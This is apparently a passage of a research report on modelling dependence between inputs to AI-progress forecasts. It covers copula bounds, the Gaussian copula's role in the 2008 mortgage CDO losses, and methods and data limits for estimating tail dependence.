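Dependence barely affects the 57% chance of at least three years of progress within a year, and positive correlation may lower that chance rather than raise it. Because the chance is just above one half, the middle of the distribution lies just above the threshold. Positive correlation widens the spread, which moves some runs below the threshold and others further above it. If two equally important inputs added up to a roughly normal total, with a 57% chance of passing a threshold under independence, a correlation of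 0.5 would lower that chance to about 56%, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to about 60%.

On these figures, Davidson and Houlden's remark about parameter values holds for three years of progress, but probably not for ten. They also simulated a version of the model in which AI automates research gradually, with a median r of 1.7 instead of 1.2 and median limits of 14 years instead of 11. The chance of ten years of progress within a year rose from 17% to 32%, which they attributed to the more aggressive inputs. By the reader's rule, changing the correlation between returns and limits from −0.5 to 0.5 has an effect of about the same size.

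### How much the extreme corner matters in this model

In the top 1% column, the two Clayton copulas again differ by a factor of 25, so a forecaster who needed to know how often both inputs are that extreme would need to choose the copula family rather than accept the software's default. The sign of the correlation still matters more, since a Gaussian correlation of −0.5 makes the joint event thousands of times rarer than a correlation of 0.5.

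The difference has little practical effect here because the ranges are bounded. The 95th percentile of the speed-up is about 28 and the 99th is about 31, both close to the maximum of 32. The corresponding values of r are 3.2 and 3.5. With the other inputs at their medians, a run with both inputs at their 95th percentiles makes ten years of progress in just under four weeks, and a run with both at their 99th takes about three weeks. Both runs count equally toward the 18%, and neither can go beyond the limits of software under any copula.

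The corner would matter more if the marginal distribution had a longer tail. Suppose the speed-up had a lognormal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile. Its 99th percentile would be about 47 instead of 31, and its 99.9th about 83. Runs at the joint extremes would then be much faster than runs just below them. Cutting off the marginal distributions removes most of what a copula with strong tail dependence could add, so it makes sense to reconsider the ranges before changing the copula.

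### Limits under any dependence

Some conclusions need no assumption about dependence. The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the smaller of their separate chances. It also can't be lower than the sum of the two chances minus 1, or lower than zero. For a copula, these are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding:

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v)

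With two inputs, the chance that both conditions hold is highest under perfect positive dependence and lowest under perfect negative dependence. The chance that the speed-up and r are both in their top quarter is therefore between 0 and 25%. The range is 0 to 40% for the reader's rule, and 18% to 58% for the weaker condition that r starts above 1 and the limits are more than ten years away.

These ranges are wide, but they exclude some claims. The chance that both inputs are in their top quarter cannot exceed 25%, whatever the dependence between them, so a forecaster who wants a figure of 30% has to change the marginal distributions. The upper bound is still 25% when three inputs must all be in their top quarter, compared with a probability of 1.6% if they are independent, and adding more inputs does not lower it.

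### When perfect correlation is not the worst case

The upper bound applies when every input has to be high. In the model, one very high input can partly make up for a moderate one, as in the run with returns of 3.6 and a speed-up of 8. The event is then closer to a total passing a threshold, so perfect correlation may not give it the highest probability.

Suppose two inputs, U and V, are each uniform between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the probability that they add up to at least 1.5 is 12.5%, the area of a triangle in the top-right corner of the unit square of possible values. If they are perfectly correlated, U equals V, so both must be at least 0.75 and the probability is 25%.

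A different arrangement doubles that probability. In it, V equals 1.5 − U when U is above 0.5, and 0.5 − U when U is below 0.5. V is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the sum is now exactly 1.5 in half of all draws. Perfect correlation reaches the threshold less often because it pairs high values with each other, and a pair like 0.95 and 0.95 overshoots by a wide margin. The new arrangement pairs each high value with a more moderate one, such as 0.95 with 0.55, so the sum just reaches the threshold.

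No arrangement can make the sum of U and V reach 1.5 in more than 50% of draws. If the sum reaches 1.5 in a share s of draws, the average U in those draws is at most 1 − s/2, the average when they contain the highest values of U. The same limit applies to V, so the average sum in those draws is at most 2 − s. Since that average must be at least 1.5, s can't be more than 0.5.

Rank correlation does little to reveal this. In the arrangement above, Spearman's rho is 0.5, but Kendall's tau is exactly zero because two draws from different halves always agree on the order of both inputs, two from the same half always disagree, and these cases are equally common. A modeller who checked only tau would see no dependence, even though these inputs pass the threshold four times as often as independent ones.

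The example applies directly to percentiles in Davidson and Houlden's model, because percentiles are uniform by definition. A speed-up of 16 with returns of 2.08 puts both inputs at their 75th percentile, for a total of 1.5. The total is also 1.5 for a speed-up of 32 with median returns, or a speed-up of 8 with returns of 3.6. If a forecaster sets every correlation to 1 as a stress test, a quarter of runs reach that total, but the marginals allow up to half. The 50% is a mathematical upper limit and not a plausible forecast, because it requires very high speed-ups to come with middling returns and middling speed-ups with very high returns, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

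## What did the 2008 crisis show about correlation models?

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 showed that people can badly underestimate how often many things will go wrong together, even when they use a model designed to estimate it. Banks and credit rating agencies used Gaussian copulas to estimate how many loans in a pool might default (go unpaid) together. The worst losses came from securities built on American mortgages, and the choice of copula was only one reason. The default rates and correlations that people put into the models also turned out to be far too low, and many of those who saw problems had little incentive to act.

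### How a pool of loans becomes safer and riskier slices

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pays investors the income from a pool of loans, bonds or mortgages. The bank that creates it divides the claims on the pool into ranked slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after losses have used up every tranche below it.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The bonds are pooled and split into two slices. The lower slice pays $1 only if neither bond defaults, and the upper slice pays $1 unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the lower slice fails 19% of the time and the upper slice 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, both slices fail 10% of the time, so the upper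 slice is no safer than a single bond. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, the upper slice fails 3.2% of the time, the same figure given earlier for two inputs both passing their 90th percentiles.

CDO pools usually contained a hundred loans or more. In the late 1980s the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek found a formula for a very large pool, which MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, reproduce. Every loan has the same default probability p, and every pair of loans has the same correlation ρ in a Gaussian copula. Then

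P(more than a share x of the loans default) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

where Φ turns a standard normal value into its percentile. Suppose each loan has a 2% chance of defaulting, and the top slice loses money only if more than 30% of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance of that is less than one in two million. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.16%, more than 3,000 times as high. The expected number of defaults is the same in both cases.

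### Li's model

Vasicek's formula covers a single period, so it gives the chance that a loan defaults within, for example, five years, but not when. The same was true of CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk that the bank J.P. Morgan released in 1997. David Li, a statistician with actuarial training, removed this limit. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated the time until each company defaults as an uncertain quantity and linked these times with a copula:

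1. Estimate a probability distribution for each company's default time from the current prices of its bonds. Investors pay less for the bonds of a company they think likely to default.
2. Draw a default time for each company from a Gaussian copula with the chosen correlations, using the sampling method described earlier.
3. Calculate what the security would pay if the companies defaulted at those times, then repeat many times and average the results.

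Suppose two companies each default at a constant rate of 10% a year. If the computer draws normal values of −1.3 and −0.8, about the 10th and 21st percentiles, the companies default after 1.0 and 2.4 years.

One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five such companies defaults within two years, with payment made at the first default. With interest at 10%, the contract is worth 58 cents today if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation lowers its value because when defaults cluster, more periods pass without one. For the same reason, correlation makes the lowest slice of a CDO safer and the top slice riskier.

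Li took the correlations from CreditMetrics, which estimated how closely the values of companies' assets moved together. He showed that CreditMetrics already used a Gaussian copula, although its creators had not described it that way. Traders only later began inferring correlations from the prices of CDO slices. According to MacKenzie and Spears, investment banks created standard slices in 2003–2004 that were based on fixed lists of companies and that many firms could buy and sell. Traders assumed that every pair of companies had the same correlation and ran the model backwards to find the "implied correlation", the value that reproduced a slice's price.

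### A different correlation for each slice

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, report that the top slice of a pool always had a higher implied correlation than the middle ones. If the model had been right, every slice would have had the same implied correlation, because the correlation is a property of the companies in the pool.

The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose traders think there is a 5.9% chance that more than 5% of the loans in the pool default, and a 0.16% chance that an economic collapse makes more than 30% default. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.1 matches the first probability but makes the second less than one in two million. A correlation of 0.3 matches the second but raises the first to 10.8%. No single correlation fits both, so a trader who prices the slices separately will get a different one for each.

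Some of the disagreement had a more mundane cause. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees explained that the model might put the extra return on a top slice at 0.03% a year, but that nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.1%. Fitting the model to the higher return then produced a higher correlation.

For some middle slices, two different correlations reproduced the price, and for others none did. J.P. Morgan's solution, which became standard, priced a slice as the difference between two larger ones that both started at zero losses. A slice covering losses from 3% to 6% of the pool was treated as a 0–6% slice minus a 0–3% slice, each with its own correlation. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit Models and the Crisis*, object that this describes the same companies in two incompatible ways within one trade. The method occasionally implied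 negative losses, which would require some bankruptcies to be reversed.

An early warning came in May 2005, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes how investors had sold insurance on the lowest slices and offset the risk with positions in the middle slices, in proportions they calculated from the model. The middle slices moved in the opposite direction from what they expected, so the hedge added to their losses. The *Wall Street Journal* explained the model's limitations on its front page more than two years before the main crisis.

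### Predicted and actual losses on the top slices

Rating agencies grade securities from AAA, the safest, down through BBB, the lowest investment grade, to C and below. The agency Fitch estimated a 0.19% chance that an AAA bond would default within ten years. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 alone, another agency, Moody's, downgraded 14% of the slices it had rated AAA in CDOs built from mortgage securities and similar assets. Of 30 such AAA slices that the bank Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to junk.

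The agency downgraded 14% of the securities it had rated safest within a year. A downgrade is not a default, so dividing 14% by 0.19% would not give the size of the forecasting error. Financial losses are more direct evidence. According to figures that MacKenzie and Spears cite, Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs of this kind, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

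CDOs built from corporate debt did much less damage than those built from mortgages. One interviewee described losses of about a billion dollars at a bank, which would have been notable in normal times but would not have threatened its survival. Banks used Gaussian copulas for both kinds of CDO, so the copula alone can't explain the difference.

### Small errors in pools built from other pools

Many mortgage CDOs were pools of slices from earlier pools. Coval and colleagues used a simulation to show how this repackaging magnifies errors. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that defaulted. The correlation within each pool was 0.20, and the pools were independent. The lowest slice took losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle slice took losses from 6% to 12%, and the top slice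 took the rest. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 middle slices into a new pool and divided it the same way.

The table gives the resulting ratings, without plus and minus signs.

| Default probability | Correlation | First pools: middle slice | First pools: top slice | Second pool: middle slice | Second pool: top slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | 0.20 | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
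| 10% | 0.20 | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | 0.20 | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| 5% | 0.40 | BB | A | B | AAA |
| 5% | 0.60 | B | BBB | C | AAA |

Doubling the default probability to 10% reduces the bonds' expected payoff by less than 3%. The middle slice of a first pool loses 8% of its expected payoff, and the AAA-rated middle slice of the second pool loses half. The slices magnify the error because each one pays in full until losses cross a threshold, and the second pool adds another set of thresholds to those of the first.

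The second pool's low risk also depends on the assumption that the first pools are independent. If the same number of bonds always defaulted in all 40, the middle slice of the second pool would lose money as often as the slices it was made from, in 2.07% of runs, instead of almost never. Mortgage pools all depended on the American housing market, so they were far from independent. By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value had other sliced securities as collateral, up from 2.6% in 1998.

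Coval and colleagues call their coefficient of 0.20 the correlation between pairs of bonds, but their results fit a Gaussian copula only if it is the weight of a shared factor in each bond's normal value. The correlation between two normal values is then 0.2², or 0.04. At a correlation of 0.04, the lowest slice loses money in 97.5% of runs and the middle slice in about 2.1%, which closely matches the published results. At a correlation of 0.20, those figures would be about 85% and 9%, and the top slice would lose money in just over 1% of runs, at least ten times the five-year rate for an AAA bond. Analysts who interpret the 0.20 differently could therefore disagree about whether the top slice deserved its rating.

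### Criticisms of the model

The best-known criticism is that a Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann pointed this out in the late 1990s, and Embrechts mentioned it in a talk in New York in March 1999. Donnelly and Embrechts recall that Li told Embrechts in the coffee break that he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. They argue that without tail dependence the model underestimates how often defaults cluster, and that many companies would have avoided AAA slices if they had tested them with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula.

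As with growth rates and doubling times, the result of such a test would have depended on whether the copula tied high values or low values together more strongly. In Li's model, a crisis means that many default times are low. A Gumbel copula ties high values together more strongly, so applying one directly to the default times, with the same rank correlation, would have made a crisis look less likely than the Gaussian did. A Clayton copula would have made a crisis look more likely, because it ties low values together more strongly.

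Setting the correlation too low can also do as much harm as choosing the wrong copula family. In the earlier example of five stocks, raising the Gaussian correlation from 0.5 to about 0.7 makes joint extremes nearly as common as switching to the t copula does. So we can't tell from the losses on mortgage CDOs alone whether the analysts chose the wrong copula or the wrong correlation.

There is good evidence that the inputs were wrong. Large-scale subprime lending (mortgages for borrowers with poor credit) dated only from the 1990s, so the default records came from a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. With little other evidence, Standard & Poor's relied largely on judgement and in 2001 gave mortgage securities of the same type a correlation of 0.3, the same as for companies in one industry. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007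 call in which Fitch's staff said that their mortgage model assumed rising house prices, would start to break down if prices stayed flat, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. A different copula would not have corrected these errors, because the default probabilities of the individual mortgages were also too low.

Another criticism is that the models used one correlation for a whole pool. A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairs, and Brigo and colleagues call it drastic to reduce them to one number. A single correlation can't represent an event that bankrupts most of one industry and spares the others. In work published in 2006, Brigo and colleagues fitted more flexible models to the prices of all the slices together and found bumps far out in the distribution of losses, which they interpreted as whole sectors defaulting at once. The bumps show that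 prices already reflected the possibility of such events, but not how often traders expected them, because market prices include a reward for bearing risk.

Donnelly and Embrechts also object that copulas are static. A copula describes one fixed joint distribution and contains no model of the economy, so users cannot work out from it what would happen if house prices fell. They think copulas work well for fairly stable insurance portfolios but fail in fast-moving markets, which is when people need them. In the month from 7 September 2008, seven major financial institutions failed or came under government control, including Lehman Brothers and three Icelandic banks.

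In 2006 the mathematician Thomas Mikosch complained more broadly that people choose copulas of every kind because they are convenient. Li's paper gives this some support. Li notes that many methods could produce a joint distribution from the same marginals, and recommends copulas as "a simple and convenient approach". The same complaint would apply to a modeller who replaced the Gaussian copula with a Clayton because the Clayton has tail dependence and an easy formula.

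### What the modellers knew

Brigo and colleagues reject the idea that mathematicians had not noticed the flaws. They had themselves warned about implied correlation in 2006, the year Merrill Lynch hosted a London conference on what should come after copulas. They argue that for mortgage CDOs the data were a bigger problem than the models. The documents for one large mortgage pool they examined listed the type of more than 2% of the properties as unknown. Brigo and colleagues had developed rival models, so they had an interest in showing that the warnings existed, but the publication dates support their account.

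MacKenzie and Spears reached a similar conclusion from 114 interviews, including 29 with "quants", the people who build financial models. They interviewed eight of the quants before the crisis, which limits the effect of hindsight. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The sample is small, but the critics had more reason than most to defend the model.

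They kept using it because their banks' procedures depended on it. Traders wanted their bonuses to reflect the expected profit from a ten-year deal in the year they made it. Accountants would allow this only if the trader used a credible model to value the deal and to show that its risks had been offset. They trusted the model that everyone else used. A trader with a better model could lose money for years while the rest of the market priced with the old one. One quant called the model "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

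The rating agencies' model also changed what it was measuring. Banks could download the agencies' software and search for the highest-yielding, and so probably riskiest, assets that would still earn an AAA rating. The resulting demand displaced the investors who had previously checked the underlying mortgages carefully. MacKenzie and Spears argue that assuming modest correlations thus helped produce huge numbers of highly correlated defaults.

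The quants who knew the models were flawed mostly worked with corporate CDOs, where the losses were survivable. Other departments often handled the mortgage CDOs and did much less modelling of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

### The formula that killed Wall Street

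In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula, the Gaussian copula, for helping to bring down the financial system. He was right that the formula was in use almost everywhere, and he reported that people had ignored warnings because it was making them so much money.

The focus on Li is harder to defend. The rating agencies' models did the most damage, and for most of that time these were single-period models like CreditMetrics, which came before Li's paper. Standard & Poor's adopted a model of default times only in December 2005, and Fitch kept its single-period model. Without Li's paper, the agencies could still have given mortgage CDOs much the same ratings. Gaussian copulas contributed to the crisis together with optimistic default rates, low assumed correlations, pools built from other pools, and a system that paid people to overlook these problems.

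### Lessons for forecasts based on judgement

Most of the data on AI progress come from years when people did nearly all of the research and investment grew fairly steadily. Correlations between trends from those years may be a poor guide to how the same quantities will behave once AI does most of the research, just as mortgage defaults during a housing boom were a poor guide to defaults in a slump.

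Errors also compound when an outcome depends on several conditions being met together. Suppose very rapid progress requires five independent conditions, and a forecaster gives each a 20% chance when 30% would be right. Her estimate for all five is 0.03% instead of 0.24%, too low by a factor of more than seven. If she made all five errors for the same reason, checking the estimates against each other would not reveal them.

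Coval and colleagues suggest treating the parameters as uncertain. In their simulation, even a 10% chance that the default probability is 10% instead of 5% would reduce the expected payoff of the second pool's AAA middle slice by about 5%. An AI forecaster can apply this idea by drawing a possible shared error once per run and using it for every input it affects, as with the unknown failure rate of the two pumps.

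Credit models and AI forecasts can both seem more precise than they are. Fitch distinguished ten investment grades whose yearly default rates ran only from 0.02% to 0.75%, and traders' correlations fitted market prices exactly because the traders had chosen them to fit. If a forecaster reports a precise probability that two inputs are both in their top 1%, that number mostly reflects the copula and correlation she chose.

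The analogy has limits. AI forecasters have no traded slices from which to infer a correlation, so they lack a source of information, but they also don't have to match a price that everyone else calculated with the same model. Their forecasts also have less effect on what they predict. A rating could change which mortgages lenders offered, whereas a forecast of the returns to software research might influence how much companies invest but has little effect on the returns themselves.

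A CDO also contains many similar loans, so using one correlation for every pair is a conceivable simplification, and later defaults can show whether it was wrong. An AI forecast has perhaps ten or thirty dissimilar inputs. Each has a single true value, so the forecaster can't test her correlations against repeated outcomes, but she has few enough important pairs to ask why each should be linked.

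## Can dependence in the tails be estimated from data?

About two thousand independent pairs of observations are enough to estimate fairly well how often two quantities are both in their top 5%. The tail dependence coefficient λ is harder to estimate because it describes a limit beyond the range of any sample, and the usual methods can give a clearly positive estimate when the true value is zero. Stock markets provide enough data to test these methods properly, but records of AI progress are much shorter, and many inputs to an AI forecast will be observed at most once.

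### Counting joint extremes

The simplest way to estimate λ is to choose a threshold for each quantity, such as the top 5% of its values, and calculate how often B is above its threshold when A is above its own. In 1,000 pairs of observations, A is in its top 5% in 50. If B is also in its top 5% in 12 of those, the estimate is 12/50, or 0.24.

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between bias and noise. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 pairs drawn from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. The true λ is zero, so the average estimate equals the bias.

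| Threshold | Pairs with A above it | Average estimate | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 100 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 50 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A higher threshold brings the estimate closer to the truth but leaves fewer observations. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, note that the best compromise is usually hard to derive. They plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a plateau, where the estimate barely changes.

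The bias matters only for estimating λ. A forecaster who wants the chance that B is in its top 5% when A is in its own top 5% can use the 0.24 without correction.

### A pair of measures

A small positive count could mean that λ is small, or that λ is zero and the threshold is too low. Coles, Heffernan and Tawn (1999), in *Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses*, proposed using two measures together to separate these cases. One is λ, which they call χ, and the other is χ̄ (chi-bar), which is Ledford and Tawn's η, mentioned earlier, rescaled to 2η − 1. χ̄ equals 1 if there is tail dependence, and it equals ρ for a Gaussian copula.

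Poon, Rockinger and Tawn (2001), in *New Extreme-Value Dependence Measures and Finance Applications*, estimate the pair as follows:

1. Convert each value to its percentile q, and then to −1/ln(q). The 95th percentile becomes 19.5 and the 99th becomes 99.5, so the new number is roughly how many observations it takes to see a value that high.
2. Keep the smaller of the two numbers in each pair. It is high only when both values are extreme.
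3. Choose a threshold u. For the m pairs whose smaller number is above u, average the natural logarithm of that number divided by u. This average is the estimate of η.
4. Calculate χ̄ as 2η − 1, with a standard error of (χ̄ + 1)/√m.
5. If χ̄ is significantly below 1, conclude that λ is zero and use χ̄ to describe the dependence. Otherwise set χ̄ to 1 and estimate λ as u × m divided by the total number of pairs.

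The last formula reduces to the earlier simple count, because about one value in u exceeds u. The test in step 5 determines whether to interpret that count as an estimate of λ.

The test needs a lot of data. If the estimate of χ̄ is 0.5, ruling out a value of 1 at the 5% level requires at least 35 pairs above the threshold. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 2,900 observations to get 35 pairs with both values in the top 5%. In a smaller sample, the procedure tends to give a positive λ because it keeps the hypothesis of tail dependence unless the data reject it.

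### Fitting a copula

A third approach uses every observation. The statistician chooses a copula family, finds the parameters that make the observed pairs most probable, and calculates λ from them using the family's formula. This gives precise estimates when the family is right. Frahm and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 pairs each from a t distribution with a true λ of 0.44. Estimates from a fitted t copula averaged 0.437 with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with a standard deviation of 0.05 for estimates from counting.

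When the chosen copula family is wrong, more data don't remove the bias in the estimate. Frahm and colleagues also fitted a Gumbel copula to data from a different copula with the same λ of 0.44. The average estimate of λ was 0.39 with both 250 and 5,000 pairs.

The choice of copula family can largely determine the estimate of tail dependence, because families with the same Kendall's tau can have very different values of λ. Fitting a copula to the full dataset does use the observations in the corner of the scatter plot, but most of the observations it has to match are elsewhere.

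Fitting the wrong marginal distributions can also distort the estimate. Frahm and colleagues drew 3,000 pairs with a Gumbel copula and heavy-tailed marginals, then converted the values to percentiles using fitted normal distributions. The visible clustering in the top corner almost disappeared. Using ranks instead avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about the shape of the marginals.

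### Finding tail dependence that isn't there

Frahm and colleagues ran the same methods on a distribution whose tails are heavier than the normal distribution's but too light to produce tail dependence, so the true λ was zero. Kendall's tau was one third, as in the earlier comparison of copula families. The methods gave these average estimates of λ.

| Method | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
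|---|---|---|---|
| Counting joint exceedances | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Fitting a Clayton copula to the corner only | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Fitting a t copula to all the data | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Assuming an extreme-value copula | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Extreme-value copulas, which include the Gumbel, describe maxima. With 5,000 pairs, the estimates in the last row had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a statistician who trusted the usual margin of error would be almost certain that λ was near 0.36. That estimate is wrong, and the larger sample made it look more reliable. Frahm and colleagues conclude that anyone estimating λ has to test for tail dependence first.

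Even a careful look at the data can fail to show whether λ is zero. In another example from the same paper, 70% of the draws come from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and the other 30% from one with a higher centre and a correlation of 0.9. This mixture has a λ of zero, but 2,000 draws from it look much like 2,000 draws from a Gumbel copula with a λ of 0.64, and the two samples give nearly the same estimates of λ at every threshold.

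If two copulas give nearly the same estimates of tail dependence at every threshold in the data, they also give nearly the same joint exceedance probabilities there. They differ for events rarer than any in the sample, so a forecaster who needs the 95th percentile can use either.

### Stock markets in rising and falling months

Markets can appear to move together more in turbulent times, as investors often say they do, even when the relationship between them is constant. In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2000) give an example with two markets, one of them the US, whose returns are jointly normal with a constant correlation of 0.5. They split the periods into halves by the size of the US return, ignoring its sign. The correlation is 0.21 in the calm half and 0.62 in the turbulent half.

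To avoid this mistake they compared real returns with what a normal distribution would produce in the same tail. They had 456 monthly returns, from 1959 to 1996, for the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. They paired the US with each of the others and fitted a model of joint extremes with the same form as a Gumbel copula, stating its strength as a correlation. For the US and the UK, the results were:

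| Distance from the average monthly return | Falls | Rises | Rises under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 percentage points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Longin and Solnik found that large stock market rises were correlated across countries roughly as a normal distribution would predict, but they rejected normality for large falls in all four pairs of countries. A Gaussian copula treats joint rises and joint falls alike, so it can't reproduce this difference.

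The estimates still rest on few events. Longin and Solnik chose their thresholds by simulation to balance bias against noise, which left between 16 and 25 months in each country's lower tail. For falls in the US and the UK, the correlation at those thresholds was 0.58, with a standard error of 0.12. In their model, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.65. Even if the model is right, 38 years of data therefore leave λ uncertain by a factor of more than two.

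The model may be wrong, because it cannot represent dependence that fades as the threshold rises. Rejecting a normal distribution doesn't establish that λ is positive, because the mixture of two normal distributions above isn't normal and its λ is zero.

### Daily returns and changing volatility

Poon and colleagues tested for tail dependence directly, using about 8,200 daily returns from the same five countries between December 1968 and May 2000. They split the data into three periods and looked at rises and falls separately. They repeated the analysis after dividing each return by the volatility that a statistical model predicted for that day, which removes the effect of calm and turbulent spells.

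This gave 84 estimates of χ̄. In 69 of them, χ̄ was significantly below 1, so Poon and colleagues rejected tail dependence. Most of these 69 were well above zero, so large moves tended to coincide, but less reliably the more extreme they were. Nearly all of the 15 exceptions came from the unadjusted returns, most consistently for falls in European markets in the last decade. λ was 0.48 for Germany and France in that period, and 0.28 for the US and the UK.

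Adjusting for volatility lowered every estimate of χ̄. Much of the dependence in the tails therefore came from markets becoming volatile together, which works like the shared divisor in a t copula. Over the three periods, extreme falls became more closely linked in the unadjusted returns but not in the adjusted ones.

The result of 69 out of 84 is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. First, turbulent days cluster, so the unadjusted returns contain fewer independent observations than the formula assumes. Poon and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, which makes the test reject too easily. Second, some thresholds were low. For large rises in the adjusted US and UK returns, about 22% of days counted as joint exceedances. With a moderate correlation, this means each market only had to be in about the top 40% of its own days, which is not extreme.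 In a later summary, Jondeau and Rockinger (2006) write more cautiously that tail dependence "may have been overstated" before researchers allowed for changing volatility.

Both studies found stronger links among falls than among rises, and that finding seems fairly secure. It is much less clear whether λ is above zero, and the answer depends on whether the statistician treats volatility as part of the dependence or as a separate cause. A forecaster must likewise decide whether to model a shared cause separately.

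### How many observations are enough?

A modeller can use the earlier comparison of copula families to work out how much data they need. If Kendall's tau is one third, both inputs fall in their top 1% in an average of 1.3 out of 1,000 independent observations under a Gaussian copula, and 4.2 under a Gumbel.

These averages differ enough to be informative, but not enough to decide between the Gaussian and the Gumbel. Suppose the modeller chooses the Gumbel if she sees three or more joint events. She will be wrong about 14% of the time if the Gaussian is right and about 21% of the time if the Gumbel is right.

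The next table shows how many observations she needs to reduce both error rates to 5%. It assumes that she knows the marginals and Kendall's tau, and that one of the two copulas is correct.

| Joint events counted | Expected in 1,000 observations, Gaussian | Expected in 1,000 observations, Gumbel | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in top 10% | 32 | 46 | About 2,200 |
| Both in top 5% | 12 | 22 | About 1,900 |
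| Both in top 1% | 1.3 | 4.2 | About 3,300 |

Of the three thresholds, the top 5% requires the fewest observations to tell the two copulas apart. Events in the top 10% are more common, but the two copulas give them more similar probabilities. Fitting the whole copula could separate these two families with even fewer observations, but the choice between them would then rely on the middle of the distribution.

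Most records of technological progress are much shorter. Ten years of quarterly data gives only forty observations, in which the expected number of joint top-5% events is 0.5 under the Gaussian copula and 0.9 under the Gumbel. The chance of seeing none is 61% under the Gaussian and 41% under the Gumbel, so a modeller who began with even odds on the two copulas and saw none should be only about 60% confident in the Gaussian. If the inputs were independent, she would see none 90% of the time, so seeing none is also weak evidence about whether dependence exists.

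### Forecast errors across technologies

When a technology has a short history, a forecaster can use data from other technologies as well. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond modelled the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with a trend, made forecasts from past data, and compared them with the actual costs. They then put the errors on a common scale and pooled them to estimate how wrong such forecasts usually are.

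Their model includes correlation between successive changes in the cost of a single technology, which affects how quickly errors grow over time. This is different from correlation between the errors for two technologies, which determines how often both beat their forecasts. Pooling errors provides good evidence about marginal distributions, but estimating joint behaviour requires comparing errors for different technologies over the same years, and there are far fewer separate periods than technologies.

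Shared shocks reduce the amount of information further. A recession or a jump in energy prices can affect dozens of technologies at once. If n errors have the same variance and a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. For 53 technologies and a modest correlation of 0.2, this is fewer than five. Adding more technologies can never raise it above 1/r, which is also five.

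Overlapping periods have a similar effect. A researcher who each month calculates growth over the previous 12 months gets 40 growth rates from 51 months of data, but the data contain only four non-overlapping 12-month periods.

### What the 2026 AI data can show

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models released since 2022. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

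METR also reported faster growth in time horizons that month. Epoch AI had found in October that growth in new computing capacity had slowed since 2023. These three trends contain very little information about how a forecaster's inputs depend on each other.

Correlating the levels of the series would be useless, because any two series that rise steadily have a Kendall's tau of 1, even if they are unrelated. The forecaster needs to compare changes in their growth rates, and if each series has one period before the change and one after, she has only two points. A correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1. Here it would be 1 between the growth of time horizons and the speed at which loss falls, and −1 between either of these and the growth of computing capacity. Taken literally, the −1 would mean that AI improves faster when computing power grows more slowly.

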